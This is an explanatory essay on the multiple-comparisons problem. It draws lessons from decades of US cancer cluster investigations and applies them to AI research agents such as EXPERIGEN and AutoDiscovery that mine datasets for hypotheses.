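# Lessons from cancer cluster investigations for AI-driven hypothesis generation

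## Disease clusters, AI data mining and the problem of many comparisons

A cancer cluster is an unusual concentration of cancer cases in one place over one period. Reports mostly come from residents, doctors and advocacy groups. Someone notices several cases on a street or in a school, suspects a nearby factory or the water supply, and asks the health department to investigate. The department must determine whether there are more cases than chance would produce and, if so, why. It usually finds no excess, and when it does find one, it very rarely identifies a cause.

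The same difficulty now arises with AI systems built on language models, which are programs that generate text and computer code. These systems search datasets on health, politics or consumer behaviour for relationships between variables and report the ones that stand out. Anyone who makes enough comparisons, by eye or by computer, will find some striking results by chance, which statisticians call the problem of multiple comparisons. A reader who does not know how many comparisons were made cannot tell how surprising a result is.

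### Observed and expected cases

*Guidelines for Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer and Environmental Concerns* (Foster, Lavery and colleagues, 2022) defines a cancer cluster as a "greater than expected number" of cases of one cancer, or of "etiologically related" cancers, among a group of people in one area during a set period. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR) issued the guidelines. Cancers are etiologically related when they share a known or suspected cause, as when one chemical is linked to several types of tumour. The 2013 edition did not have this restriction, so a mixture of unrelated cancers could qualify.

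Defining a cluster means deciding which cancers to count, among which people, within what boundary and over what period. Foster and colleagues warn that moving the boundary can create or hide a cluster by accident, and the choice of years changes both the number of cases and the number expected. About half of men and a third of women in the United States will be diagnosed with cancer in their lifetimes, so people who look for cases in almost any neighbourhood will find some.

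To calculate how many cases to expect in an area, epidemiologists take the rate for each age group in a larger reference population, usually the whole state, multiply it by the number of local residents in that group, and add the results. They adjust for age because most cancers become more common as people get older, so a town with many retirees could otherwise appear to have too many cases. The observed number of cases divided by the expected number is the standardized incidence ratio (SIR). An SIR of 1.0 means that the area has as many cases as expected. The table below shows an illustrative county from Foster and colleagues, with a ratio added for each age group.

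| Age group | Residents | State cases per 1,000 | Expected cases | Observed cases | SIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 20,000 | 1 | 20 | 50 | 2.50 |
| 50–59 | 23,000 | 7 | 161 | 150 | 0.93 |
| 60–69 | 25,000 | 10 | 250 | 200 | 0.80 |
| 70 and over | 15,000 | 15 | 225 | 250 | 1.11 |
| Total | 83,000 | | 656 | 650 | 0.99 |

The county's SIR is 650/656, or 0.99. Case counts vary even where the underlying risk stays the same, so epidemiologists put a 95% confidence interval around the ratio. The method used to calculate this range would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions. A common formula is (√O ± 0.98)² ÷ E, where O is the observed number of cases and E the expected number. Here it gives a range of 0.92 to 1.07, which includes 1.0, so the county as a whole shows no statistically significant excess.

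The row for people in their forties has 50 cases where the state's rates predict 20, and the same formula gives an interval for the ratio from about 1.9 to 3.2. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, even with four age groups to pick from, and a real health department would want to follow it up. The guidelines use the example to teach the arithmetic and do not comment on this row, but it shows how much the result depends on which age groups are reported. An analyst who reported only the forties would describe a county with two and a half times the normal rate, even though the county's total is ordinary.

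### What a significance test measures

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no real effect. In a cluster inquiry, the null hypothesis is that the area has the same underlying cancer rate as the reference population. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect and the statistical model were correct.

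Suppose that the state's rates predict one case on a certain street over ten years, and five occur. If cases fall independently at the state's rate, the probability of five or more is about 0.4%, or roughly 1 in 270. This probability is the p-value. Researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below a threshold, alpha, which they usually set at 0.05, and the street's p-value is well below that. People often misread the 0.4% as the probability that chance explains the five cases. The calculation assumes that only chance is at work, so it cannot measure how likely that assumption is.

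A statistical test can indicate a difference where none exists, which is a type I error or false positive, or miss a real difference, which is a type II error or false negative. Alpha is the false-positive rate that researchers accept for a single test. Power is the probability that the test detects a real effect of a given size, and study planners usually aim for 80%.

Statistical power grows with the number of people in a study, but a neighbourhood's population limits how many can be included. If the true risk on the street were double the state's, the street would average two cases per decade instead of one. A test at the 0.05 level needs at least four cases to reach significance, and a street that averages two will have four or more in only about one decade in seven. Small-area tests therefore miss most real effects of moderate size.

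### Why many tests produce false findings

A significance threshold of 0.05 limits the chance of a false positive to one in twenty for a single test. Across twenty independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance of no false positives is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. For a hundred such tests, it exceeds 99%. Foster and colleagues likewise note that a health department that computes many SIRs should expect about 5% of them to reach significance by chance.

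The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below alpha by dividing alpha by the number of tests, so with twenty tests each p-value has to fall below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. The correction is simple but greatly reduces power. At 0.0025 the street with five cases is no longer significant, because significance now requires six, and the chance of detecting a doubled risk there falls from about 14% to under 2%. Foster and colleagues mention that an agency computing many SIRs can either use a stricter alpha or keep 0.05 and consider the number of tests when interpreting the results.

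The false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported findings that are false, is a more lenient measure. An analyst who reports forty findings at an FDR of 10% should expect about four to be false. Procedures that control this rate are the usual choice when there are thousands of hypotheses.

### How an AI analyst searches a dataset

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines such agents as systems in which a language model carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. An AI analyst is an agent of this kind that works on data. Given a dataset and a description of its columns, it proposes variables and a relationship between them, decides how to measure each variable, and writes and runs the code for a statistical test. It uses the output to choose the next hypothesis or revise the current one, and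 repeats the cycle until its budget runs out. It then selects the results worth reporting and writes an explanation of them.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta et al., 2026) describes EXPERIGEN, a system that divides this work between two agents. A Generator proposes a hypothesis from a summary of the dataset and a few sample records. An Experimenter decides which features to measure and which variables to control for, and has a language model label features that need judgement, such as whether a comment cites evidence. It then runs the tests and returns a p-value and an effect size. The Generator revises the hypothesis using these results, and the process repeats for several rounds. Hypotheses that pass go into a bank, which steers later proposals away from what the system has already found.

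One run used data from a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. The Generator proposed that earlier replies persuade more often. After six rounds of testing, the system had also found that the first reply has a separate advantage, succeeding 19.9% of the time compared with 9.5% for other replies.

The repeated rounds can also expose a bad hypothesis. In a collection of speeches from the US Congress, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicted that the speaker was a Republican, with a p-value below 0.001. An earlier method accepted the pattern, while EXPERIGEN found it too but kept testing. The phrase is procedural, the majority party uses it about three times as often as the minority, and about 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. When the Experimenter controlled for majority status, the link with party disappeared,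 and in a Congress with a Democratic majority it reversed. The original association was due to confounding by a third factor, control of the floor. No correction for multiple comparisons would have caught this, because the association had little to do with chance.

EXPERIGEN corrects for its own search, but mainly within each line of inquiry. If the Generator may refine a hypothesis up to four times, the p-value must fall below 0.05 divided by four, regardless of how many separate starting hypotheses there are. With thirty starting hypotheses, none of them true, and a full 5% risk on each, the chance of at least one false acceptance would be about 79%. Sengupta and colleagues apply a stricter check when they compare methods. They count a hypothesis as valid only if it remains significant, after a Bonferroni correction, on data kept out of the search. By that count, EXPERIGEN finds two to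 four times as many valid hypotheses as the other methods.

They also report a "false discovery rate" below 5%, against 20–25% for earlier methods, but they define it as the share of accepted hypotheses that human experts rejected. This differs from the statistical false discovery rate, because an expert can reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one. In a separate study, five professors rated a sample of EXPERIGEN's hypotheses for novelty and quality. Their instructions explained the p-value as the probability that a result is due to chance, the misreading described earlier.

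A second system, described in *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), starts with a dataset and no question. Before each test, the system asks its language model several times whether the hypothesis is true and estimates the model's belief from the answers. It does this again once the test results are in. If the belief has moved from one side of even odds to the other, the system records a surprise, and it searches more heavily around hypotheses that have led to surprises. Agarwal and colleagues set a budget of 500 hypotheses for each dataset. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) opened the system to outside researchers in February 2026 with the same cap on each run, and by the end of May they had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses, according to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026).

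If a system tested 500 relationships that do not exist, about 25 would still reach a p-value below 0.05. The surprise score does not correct for this, because the system computes it for each hypothesis separately, regardless of how many it has already tried.

### Generating a hypothesis and testing it

Searching data for a pattern generates a hypothesis, which must then be tested with evidence that was not used to suggest it. If an analyst picks the most extreme of many patterns, that pattern is extreme partly by chance, and a p-value calculated from the same data will make the evidence for it look stronger than it is.

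Some AI systems test hypotheses but do not generate them. In *Fisher-R1* (2026), an agent receives a question, a dataset and a description of the data. It chooses a statistical method, runs the analysis and returns a p-value and a decision on whether to reject the null hypothesis. The evaluators compare both with a hidden answer key. Because the question is fixed in advance, the agent can choose only the method.

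AutoDiscovery's best-known result so far came from a search and was then tested on independent data. The system searched The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public dataset, and flagged unexpectedly strong immune activity in invasive lobular carcinoma, a breast cancer that doctors had considered a poor candidate for immunotherapy. Researchers at the Providence Swedish Cancer Institute then found the same signature in an independent set of patients and confirmed it in tumour samples in the laboratory, as Ai2 (2026) announced in August. They cautioned, according to GeekWire's *AI turns up a promising finding in cancer data*, that this does not prove that immunotherapy would work in these patients. The original search supplied the idea, and the evidence for the immune signal comes mainly from the second dataset and the laboratory work.

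Sengupta and colleagues also ran an experiment to test one of EXPERIGEN's hypotheses, that web forms with a centred layout and a soft shadow attract more sign-ups. A consumer brand randomly split its page traffic between its old design and a new one. The new design drew 15,100 sign-ups and the old one 3,400. Random assignment deals with both confounding and selection, but health agencies can almost never use it to test whether a suspected exposure causes cancer.

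### The resident and the agent

A resident who notices five cancers on one street would have been just as struck by five cases at a school or workplace, of another disease, or in another decade. The resident has therefore checked more than that street. The p-value of 0.4% is valid only if someone chose the street before counting the cases. In a city with a thousand such streets, chance alone would put five or more cases on three or four of them. The health department hears about those streets and not the others, because people who see nothing unusual don't call.

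Similarly, an AI analyst that reports a correlation may not mention all the variables, subgroups and model specifications it examined. The search space is everything it compared or could have compared before picking out the pattern. The same p-value is much weaker evidence after a search of 500 hypotheses than after a single planned test. The parallel with disease clusters is an inference from separate bodies of research, and it has limits.

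AI data mining has one advantage here, because a computer can log every test it runs, whereas nobody can reconstruct everything that a city's residents noticed and dismissed. However, developers don't always publish those logs. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working research systems and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces that a reader would need to reproduce a run.

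## What decades of cancer cluster investigations found

Nobody has a list of the streets that residents looked at and dismissed, but health agencies keep reports on the clusters they investigated. Those reports are the best record of what happens when people notice a pattern first and look for an explanation afterwards. Only one of 428 investigations in American communities found a clear cause.

### Counting the investigations

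Goodman, Naiman and colleagues (2012), in *Cancer clusters in the USA*, tried to collect every public report of a community cancer cluster that a state or federal agency had investigated between January 1990 and September 2011. They searched the internet, the medical literature and agency websites, then phoned or emailed the health departments of all 50 states and the District of Columbia to ask about any they had missed. Agencies rarely publish this work in journals. State health departments supplied 367 of the investigations, ATSDR supplied 56, and only five came from peer-reviewed papers.

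The reviewers left out workplace clusters, infectious diseases, and cases where an agency checked cancer rates because of a known hazard, such as a chemical spill, rather than a suspected excess of cases. Most of the remaining investigations started with a pattern and then looked for an explanation, as an AI analyst often does.

The 428 investigations came from 38 states. Some looked at several cancers, so the reviewers counted 567 cancers of concern, which ranged from one type of childhood liver tumour to "all cancers". Investigators confirmed an excess for 72 of these (13%). Three investigations reported some link to a suspected exposure, and only one of them identified a cause with certainty. The National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Clusters* page still uses this review to summarise the record, but gives the number of investigations as 576, probably a slip for 567, the number of cancers.

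Goodman and colleagues counted a cluster as confirmed only if the report showed a statistically significant excess of the cancer that the community had named in advance, in the group of people it had named. If residents worried about all cancers, and the agency tested ten types separately in men and women and found two significant results, the cluster was not confirmed unless the total for all cancers was also high. The same rule would exclude the county described earlier if its residents had worried about cancer in general, because the total there was ordinary and only people in their forties had more cases than expected.

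The reviewers used a looser rule for Texas, counting a cluster as confirmed whenever the state agency said that it deserved further investigation or observation, sometimes without clear evidence of a raised rate. They did this because most Texan complaints concerned all cancers, but the state's investigators usually analysed each type separately, so there was often no overall result to check. Texas accounts for 119 of the 428 investigations and, in the review's state-by-state table, 15 of the 72 confirmed excesses. The reviewers also gave the benefit of the doubt to reports that studied causes without first comparing rates, assuming that earlier work had established the excess.

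The 57 confirmed excesses may not all have had a local cause. Testing 567 cancers at the 0.05 level would produce about 14 significant excesses by chance if the tests were two-sided, or 28 if they were one-sided. The number of chance excesses should be higher here, because residents reported these places after noticing cases there.

The record also has gaps. New York told the reviewers that it had conducted numerous investigations, but most are not public, and only five appear in the count. Kansas, Nebraska, North Dakota and Vermont usually answer inquiries by phone, by letter or at public meetings and publish nothing. Illinois and Texas together account for 60% of the investigations. According to the 2013 edition of the federal guidelines, *Investigating Suspected Cancer Clusters and Responding to Community Concerns*, by Abrams, Anderson and colleagues, state and local agencies receive about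 1,000 inquiries a year and resolve most of them in the initial response. At that rate, the 428 published investigations represent about 2% of the inquiries made over the period.

Goodman and colleagues doubt that the missing files contain important discoveries. One department that could not share its reports told them it had carried out more than 300 investigations over several decades and never identified a cause. The CDC investigated 108 community clusters between 1961 and 1982 and found no well-established cause for any of them. In 1990, Minnesota reported on more than 500 investigations, of which six were full-scale studies, and the only one with an important result for public health concerned a workplace.

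### The three investigations that reported a link

The one clear success was in South Carolina, where investigators found a pronounced excess of pleural cancer, which affects the lining of the lungs, in a single postal district near Charleston. When they widened the search to three counties, the rate was four times what statewide figures predicted, and the excess had lasted for more than 20 years. They then found that 12 of the 19 people in the cluster had worked at the Charleston naval shipyard. A fourfold rate implies around 14 excess cases among the 19, so the shipyard can account for most of them.

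Researchers had already linked asbestos in shipyards to this type of cancer on both coasts, so the investigation explained a local pattern without adding to knowledge of what causes cancer. The cause was also occupational, although the review had excluded workplace clusters. The cases clustered because the men lived near the yard where they had worked.

The Woburn cluster, in Massachusetts, is much better known, partly through the book and film *A Civil Action*. State and federal investigators found a clear excess of childhood leukemia there in the 1980s, among boys but not girls. The sick children did not differ in medical history or exposure from two matched comparison groups. Costas, Knorr and Condon re-examined the cases in 2002, using estimates of each family's exposure to water from two contaminated town wells. They tested exposure in the two years before conception, during pregnancy,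 from birth to diagnosis, and over all three periods combined.

None of the odds ratios was significant. (An odds ratio compares the odds of exposure among people with a disease to the odds among people without it, and a value of 1 means no association.) The odds ratio for exposure during pregnancy was 8.33, but its confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 94.67, so the data were compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk to one more than ninety times higher. However, risk rose significantly across three levels of exposure during pregnancy (never, least and most). Exposure after birth showed no association.

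A trend that appears in one period out of four is weaker evidence than a trend in the only period tested. If there were no real effect, four independent tests at the 0.05 level would give at least one false positive about 19% of the time. The chance is somewhat lower here because the periods overlap. But exposure during pregnancy could plausibly matter, because the first genetic changes in childhood leukemia occur before birth. Costas and colleagues advised caution because the confidence intervals were so wide.

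The remaining cluster was in Dover Township, New Jersey, and especially its Toms River section, where residents suspected water and air pollution from nearby industrial sites. Investigators found significant excesses of acute lymphocytic leukemia and of brain and nervous system cancers among girls under five in Toms River, but not among boys. They calculated many odds ratios for leukemia and exposure, most of them near 1, some significantly raised and others significantly lowered. The state health department concluded that several environmental factors were associated with leukemia in girls exposed before birth, but not in boys.

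Leukemia rose only among boys in Woburn and only among girls in Toms River. A real carcinogen could affect one sex more than the other, and the two towns did not have identical pollution. But chance could also have raised the rate in a different subgroup in each town. Goodman and colleagues note that nobody has confirmed either finding in another setting. Both clusters remain unexplained, but the evidence does not show that the water was harmless.

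### Workplace investigations

Cancer clusters in workplaces should be easier to investigate than those in communities, because employers know who worked where, investigators can sample the air and review chemical records, and workers often have heavier exposures than the public. In the United States, employers, employees and unions can ask the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), part of CDC, to evaluate a suspected hazard. *Health Hazard Evaluations of occupational cancer cluster concerns* (Shi, Rinsky and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the 174 evaluations of suspected cancer clusters that NIOSH completed between 2001 and 2020.

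Investigators determined whether a cluster existed in 158 of the investigations, and in 151 they found none. In the other seven they judged that a cluster existed but could not identify any occupational exposure to a carcinogen that explained it.

Most of the concerns were weak from the start. In 71% of the evaluations, the cases involved several types of cancer, and people most often reported breast, lung and colorectal cancer, which are common everywhere. Investigators calculated cancer rates in only 14 evaluations, so a finding of "no cluster" usually rested on professional judgement about the types of cancer, the known exposures and the timing, rather than on a comparison of observed and expected cases.

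Shi and colleagues describe the seven positive determinations in a supplement, *Characteristics and findings of seven completed NIOSH Health Hazard Evaluations*. Most involved very few cases, such as three hairy cell leukemias among miners, three kidney cancers in two years at a healthcare employer and three glioblastomas (an aggressive brain tumour) at a manufacturer. One involved 12 cancers of seven types in an educational workplace. In another, from 2002, the investigators thought there might be an excess of brain cancers but lacked the data for a firm conclusion.

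Five thyroid cancers at another healthcare employer came closest to having an explanation, since some employees worked with ionizing radiation, but the investigators judged the added risk from that radiation to be minimal. They concluded that the cases might be a coincidence or might have an unrecognized cause, and they had no way to tell which.

### Why a single cluster teaches so little

In February 1989, health officials and researchers met in Atlanta for the National Conference on Clustering of Health Events. In his keynote, later published as *A sobering start for the cluster busters' conference*, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that studies of individual clusters do not advance the understanding of disease. Goodman and colleagues summarize his five reasons, and there are examples of most of them in their own review and in the record of workplace investigations.

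Rothman argued that individual clusters contain too few cases for useful research. The Woburn study of a few children, for example, produced an interval from 0.73 to 94.67, which is too wide to establish much. Rothman also objected that reported clusters often have a vague definition of disease or mix several diseases together. In the later review, 281 of the perceived clusters concerned "all cancers". A single cause is unlikely to raise the rate of every kind of cancer, so investigators of such a mixture have no clear hypothesis to test.

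Rothman objected on statistical grounds that people choose the population after seeing the cases. They draw the boundary around the houses where patients live, which leaves out healthy neighbours and inflates the rate. He compared this to a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a wall and then paints the target around the bullet hole. Officials in Minnesota, writing about a suspected brain cancer cluster, compared it to choosing lottery numbers after the draw.

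Exposures are usually no better defined. Reports often mention only "chemicals from a nearby landfill", without naming a substance or estimating how much reached anyone. Of the 48 brain cancer clusters in the review, 24 had no suspected exposure. Rothman's remaining concern was that publicity can make unbiased data hard or impossible to collect. For example, parents who have read that the town's water causes leukemia may recall how much their child drank differently from parents who have not.

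More money does not seem to solve these problems. Goodman and colleagues found that states with the resources for deeper investigations were no more likely to reach a definite conclusion than states that produced only a few reports.

Some of Rothman's reasons apply to AI analysts better than others, though this is an inference from the two literatures. The problem of choosing the target after seeing the data applies fully. An agent with a million records avoids the problem of small numbers at first, but the problem returns when the agent divides the records into small subgroups. Vague definitions are also a problem when an agent decides how to measure a loosely defined concept. Publicity has no obvious counterpart in a dataset that already exists.

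### Clusters that did reveal a cause

Doctors have nevertheless discovered important causes of cancer by noticing clusters. Three of the best-known discoveries are that vaginal cancer can follow prenatal exposure to diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic estrogen; that vinyl chloride causes angiosarcoma of the liver; and that asbestos causes mesothelioma. The table gives the numbers from the original reports.

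| Discovery | Cases | How rare the disease was | Exposure among the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES and vaginal adenocarcinoma, Boston, 1971 | 8 young women | The hospital had recorded no vaginal cancer in a woman under 50 before 1966 | 7 of 8 mothers took DES in pregnancy, against none of 32 comparison mothers |
| Vinyl chloride and liver angiosarcoma, Kentucky, 1974 | 4 men in a section with about 270 workers | About 25 cases a year in the whole United States | All 4 had worked in the section for at least 14 years |
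| Asbestos and pleural mesothelioma, South Africa, 1960 | 33 patients | No other cases in 10,000 lungs examined over five years | 32 of 33 had probable contact with asbestos |

Arthur Herbst, a gynecologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, treated several young women with a vaginal cancer that doctors there had not seen in patients of that age. According to the epidemiologist Dick Clapp, one patient mentioned that her mother had taken DES during pregnancy, which prompted the doctors to ask the others. Doctors had prescribed the drug in the 1950s and 1960s to prevent miscarriage. An Arizona State University article, *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, describes how Herbst and two colleagues then tested the possible link. They matched each patient with four women without the cancer who had been born in the same hospital within five days of her, and interviewed all the mothers about drugs, bleeding,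 smoking, X-rays and earlier miscarriages.

The test was not entirely independent, because seven of the eight cases had prompted the hypothesis, but the difference was too large for that to matter much. If the seven mothers who took DES had been spread at random among the 40 in the study, the chance that all seven would be patients' mothers would be about 1 in 2.3 million, ignoring the matching. If the doctors had asked about a thousand drugs, a Bonferroni correction would still give a p-value of about 0.0004. Bleeding and earlier miscarriages were also more common among the patients' mothers, but these were the problems for which doctors prescribed DES. Later studies confirmed the link in other women.

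A physician at a B.F. Goodrich plant in Kentucky and the company's medical director realized that men with the same rare liver cancer all worked in one department, where workers turned vinyl chloride gas into plastic. CDC's *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1974) described four cases between September 1967 and December 1973. None of the men had ever been exposed to thorium dioxide or arsenic, the two substances then known to cause this cancer.

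The United States had about 205 million people in 1970, so at 25 cases a year, the expected number of cases among 270 people over that period was about 0.0002. Four cases is nearly 20,000 times as many. The true ratio is smaller, because more than 270 people passed through the section over the years and all of them were adults, but even a tenfold correction would leave it at about 2,000, compared with a fourfold excess in Charleston.

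CDC sent an epidemiologist, who confirmed the outbreak and found precancerous liver damage in heavily exposed workers other than the four men. In 1974 the federal workplace regulator proposed cutting the permitted level of vinyl chloride in the air from 500 parts per million to 1. That limit later nearly eliminated new cases among these workers, according to CDC's 1997 editorial note on the report.

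The South African cluster was harder to trace. Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand (1960), in *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province*, had two early clues: asbestos in their first patient's lungs, and ten patients from a hospital that received suspected tuberculosis cases from a large asbestos mining area. But the patients included housewives, farmers, cattle herders, an insurance agent and an accountant, and none of those first patients was working in the mines at the time. The researchers traced where each person had lived and worked decades earlier. The accountant, for example, had lived in a mining district as a young child and left at seven.

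This evidence was weaker than the DES study in one respect, because it had no comparison group. Contact with asbestos could mean a few short visits to the mines, and many patients came from the region where one of the doctors practised, so a high share would have had some contact whether or not asbestos caused their disease. But Wagner and colleagues also described four patients who had been exposed to asbestos in industry. One was a storekeeper who had never been near the mines but had worked as a young man in a factory that insulated its pipes and boilers with the same type of asbestos, so where the doctors worked cannot explain his case.

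All three diseases were so rare that even a handful of cases was far more than chance would plausibly produce, even after a wide search. The relative risks were very large, and nearly all the patients shared one specific exposure: a drug, a gas in one part of a factory, or a mineral. A residential cluster of common cancers usually has none of these features. Rarity alone is not enough, though, since investigators found no cause for the three miners' hairy cell leukemia, which is also an unusual disease.

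The three discoveries are also a selected sample. People remember them because they turned out to be right, and nobody has counted the doctors who noticed a similar coincidence, asked about a drug or a factory, and found nothing. The three cases therefore show that a cluster can reveal a cause, but not how often that happens.

### What "spurious" means

People often dismiss suspected cancer clusters as spurious, as they do patterns found by automated search. "Spurious" can mean that there was no excess of cases, that the excess arose by chance, or that it had a cause investigators could not find. These possibilities call for different responses, but the published record does not always distinguish them.

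Most investigations of suspected clusters do not confirm an excess. In the 2012 review, investigators did not confirm one for 495 of the 567 cancers. Often the residents had noticed a normal number of cases of common diseases. But investigators can also miss a real excess, because small areas give tests little statistical power and people move. Abrams and colleagues cite a California study of 380 children with leukemia in which about 65% had changed address between birth and diagnosis. For adult cancers that take decades to develop, many exposed residents may have left before they became ill, and their cases will appear in another area's statistics.

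An excess of cases can also be real but have no common cause, as when a few streets in a city reach five cases by chance. A search for a common cause cannot succeed then, but an investigator who tests enough chemicals will probably find one that seems to fit.

The remaining possibility is an excess whose cause nobody identified, as may have happened in Fallon, Nevada. Significantly more children and teenagers there developed leukemia than expected, with all the cases occurring within three years and most within one. Abrams and colleagues describe it as one of the largest suspected clusters that CDC and other agencies investigated. The studies found no significant association with environmental contaminants. Some researchers think the timing suggests an infection, perhaps one that arrived with military personnel at the local naval air station, but nobody has identified one.

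Investigators reported no link to an exposure for 69 of the 72 confirmed excesses in the review. The reports cannot show how many of these excesses were due to chance and how many had an undiscovered cause. In many cases, investigators had not looked very hard for a cause. Goodman and colleagues note that some reports had no exposure data, and that some agencies did not regard the search for causes as part of their job. Only three investigations considered an infectious agent.

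Some clusters also have ordinary explanations that a search for pollution would miss. When researchers mapped prostate cancer in Maryland, they found four significant clusters of high or low rates. The pattern changed after they adjusted for patients' age, race and year of diagnosis, and changed again after they adjusted for the area's income and education. Rates of a cancer that doctors often find by screening depend partly on who gets screened. This resembles EXPERIGEN's finding about the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", where the association was real but the obvious explanation was wrong.

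### Replies and proposals since 2012

Goodman and colleagues concluded that more spending on the same methods would not improve the understanding of cancer. Suzanne Condon of the Massachusetts health department, who had helped re-examine the Woburn cases, and two colleagues replied in a 2013 letter. They argued that agencies have a duty to respond to worried residents, that investigations are a chance to teach people about cancer and its prevention, and that an agency that stopped responding could miss the rare cluster with a discoverable cause. Shi and colleagues defend workplace investigations on similar grounds and note that about one-third of known human carcinogens were first identified in workplace studies.

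The two sides are mostly judging different things. Community investigations have a very poor record of discovering causes, and Condon and her colleagues had no list of successes to counter that. The investigations may still be worthwhile as a public service, but Goodman and colleagues did not try to measure that.

*Cancer Cluster Investigations* (Goodman, LaKind and colleagues, 2014) summarizes a two-day workshop on better methods that researchers and health officials held in April 2013. Several of the proposals would improve the data. Cancer registries record a patient's address at diagnosis, but the relevant address may be from 20 years earlier. Commercial directories can help investigators find that earlier address. In a study of bladder cancer in Michigan, the addresses in one directory matched the self-reported ones for 71.5% of participants. Registries can also take up to two years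 to record all the cases from a given period, and software that reads pathology reports as they arrive could shorten the delay.

Other proposals would change what counts as a case. Tumours of the same organ can have different causes, and tumours of different organs can share a mutation and perhaps a cause, so the workshop suggested grouping cases by molecular features. The 2022 federal guidelines moved slightly in this direction by counting only cancers that are of the same type or have related causes. Investigators could also test residents for early biological signs of cancer risk. This would give a study more people to work with, because a carcinogen may change cells in many people but cause tumours in only a few. The workshop wanted researchers to check these markers against disease first.

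The group also recommended a closer look at infections, particularly for childhood leukemia. Seven children in Milan were diagnosed with acute lymphoblastic leukemia within four weeks, several weeks after an outbreak of H1N1 influenza. The researchers who reported the cases considered this compatible with the theory that an abnormal response to a common infection can trigger the disease in susceptible children. The cluster is suggestive at most, because influenza is common and most outbreaks are not followed by a leukemia cluster.

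The most ambitious idea was to measure the "exposome", everything a person is exposed to from birth to death, as laboratories now sequence a genome. In 2014 the technology was only a concept. With it, investigators who found no cause could no longer say that nobody had measured the right chemical, but they would also have thousands of new comparisons to make for every cluster.

Workshop participants raised this concern about continuous monitoring, in which a health department uses software to scan its cancer registry for unusual concentrations without waiting for a resident to call. Departments already scan daily for influenza and asthma attacks, which are common and change quickly, but cancer rates change slowly, and case counts in small areas are low and unstable. Goodman, LaKind and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to show, before health departments adopt cancer scanning, that it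 is useful despite multiple comparisons and people's moves between exposure and diagnosis. They also asked for an assessment of the potential harm from false positives. A department may be obliged to investigate and explain every cluster the software flags, and some departments lack the resources.

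## How chance produces clusters, and how to test a whole map at once

Foster and colleagues report that about half of the health agencies they surveyed routinely check their cancer data for areas with high rates, though the practice has not been proven useful. Federal guidelines encourage the rest to do the same. An agency that does this needs to know how many high rates it would find if no area had any special risk, and it needs a test that accounts for every area it examined.

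### Cases scattered at random

Suppose a region has 1,000 census tracts and, based on the state's rates, we expect one case of a certain cancer in each tract over ten years. Suppose also that everyone has the same risk and that one person's cancer does not affect a neighbour's risk. The number of cases in a tract then follows the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k cases is e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!, where λ is the expected number of cases. With λ equal to 1, the region should look like this.

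| Cases in a tract | Probability | Tracts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 368 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 368 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 184 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 61 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 15 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 0.0006 | fewer than 1 |

Only 368 tracts have the number of cases that the state's rates predict. About 19 have four or more, at least four times the expected rate, and testing any one of them alone would give a p-value of 0.019 or less. The probability that a given tract has five or more cases is 0.0037, the same as for the street described earlier. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 tracts has five or more is 1 − (1 − 0.0037)^1000, or 97%.

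People tend to expect random events to be more evenly spread than they are. Gawande (1999), in *The Cancer-Cluster Myth*, describes how German bombs hit some parts of South London several times during the Second World War and missed others entirely. Londoners concluded that German spies lived in the areas that had escaped. The statistician William Feller later analysed the hits and found that they matched a random pattern.

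The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Gawande about a similar case from the 1973 Yom Kippur War. One Israeli squadron had lost four planes and another had lost none, and air force officials wanted to look for differences between them, such as how often the pilots had seen their wives. Kahneman advised them to stop. If each lost plane was equally likely to come from either squadron, there was a one in eight chance that all four would come from the same one. An investigation would have found some difference between the squadrons, because any two groups differ in many ways.

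The size of the areas strongly affects how often chance produces high rates. If an analyst divides each of the 1,000 tracts into ten blocks, each block expects a tenth of a case. About 950 of the 10,000 blocks will then have at least one case, and so at least ten times the expected rate, and about 47 will have two or more. If the analyst instead merges the tracts into 100 districts that each expect ten cases, a fourfold excess becomes practically impossible, and even a doubled rate will appear somewhere in only about three maps out of ten. The highest and lowest rates on a map of small areas therefore tend to come from the places with the fewest people.

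A health department can also compare a whole map with the Poisson distribution. If some tracts have a real excess, more than the 19 expected by chance should have four or more cases. *The four county study of childhood cancer* made this kind of comparison for communities in California after an alarm in one of them. It found no excess rates in the other communities, although the one that had prompted the study was unusual.

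### Eighty cancers in 5,000 tracts

Residents may notice an excess of any type of cancer. Gawande cites an estimate by Raymond Neutra, who was California's chief environmental health investigator. Neutra calculated that, with a registry of 80 cancers, 2,750 of the state's 5,000 census tracts (55%) would have a statistically significant excess of at least one cancer by chance.

Gawande does not give the significance threshold, but a threshold of 1% reproduces the figure. At that threshold, the chance that a tract has no false positives in 80 independent tests is 0.99^80, or about 45%, so about 2,760 of the 5,000 tracts (55%) would have at least one. At the more usual threshold of 5%, all but about 80 tracts would have at least one.

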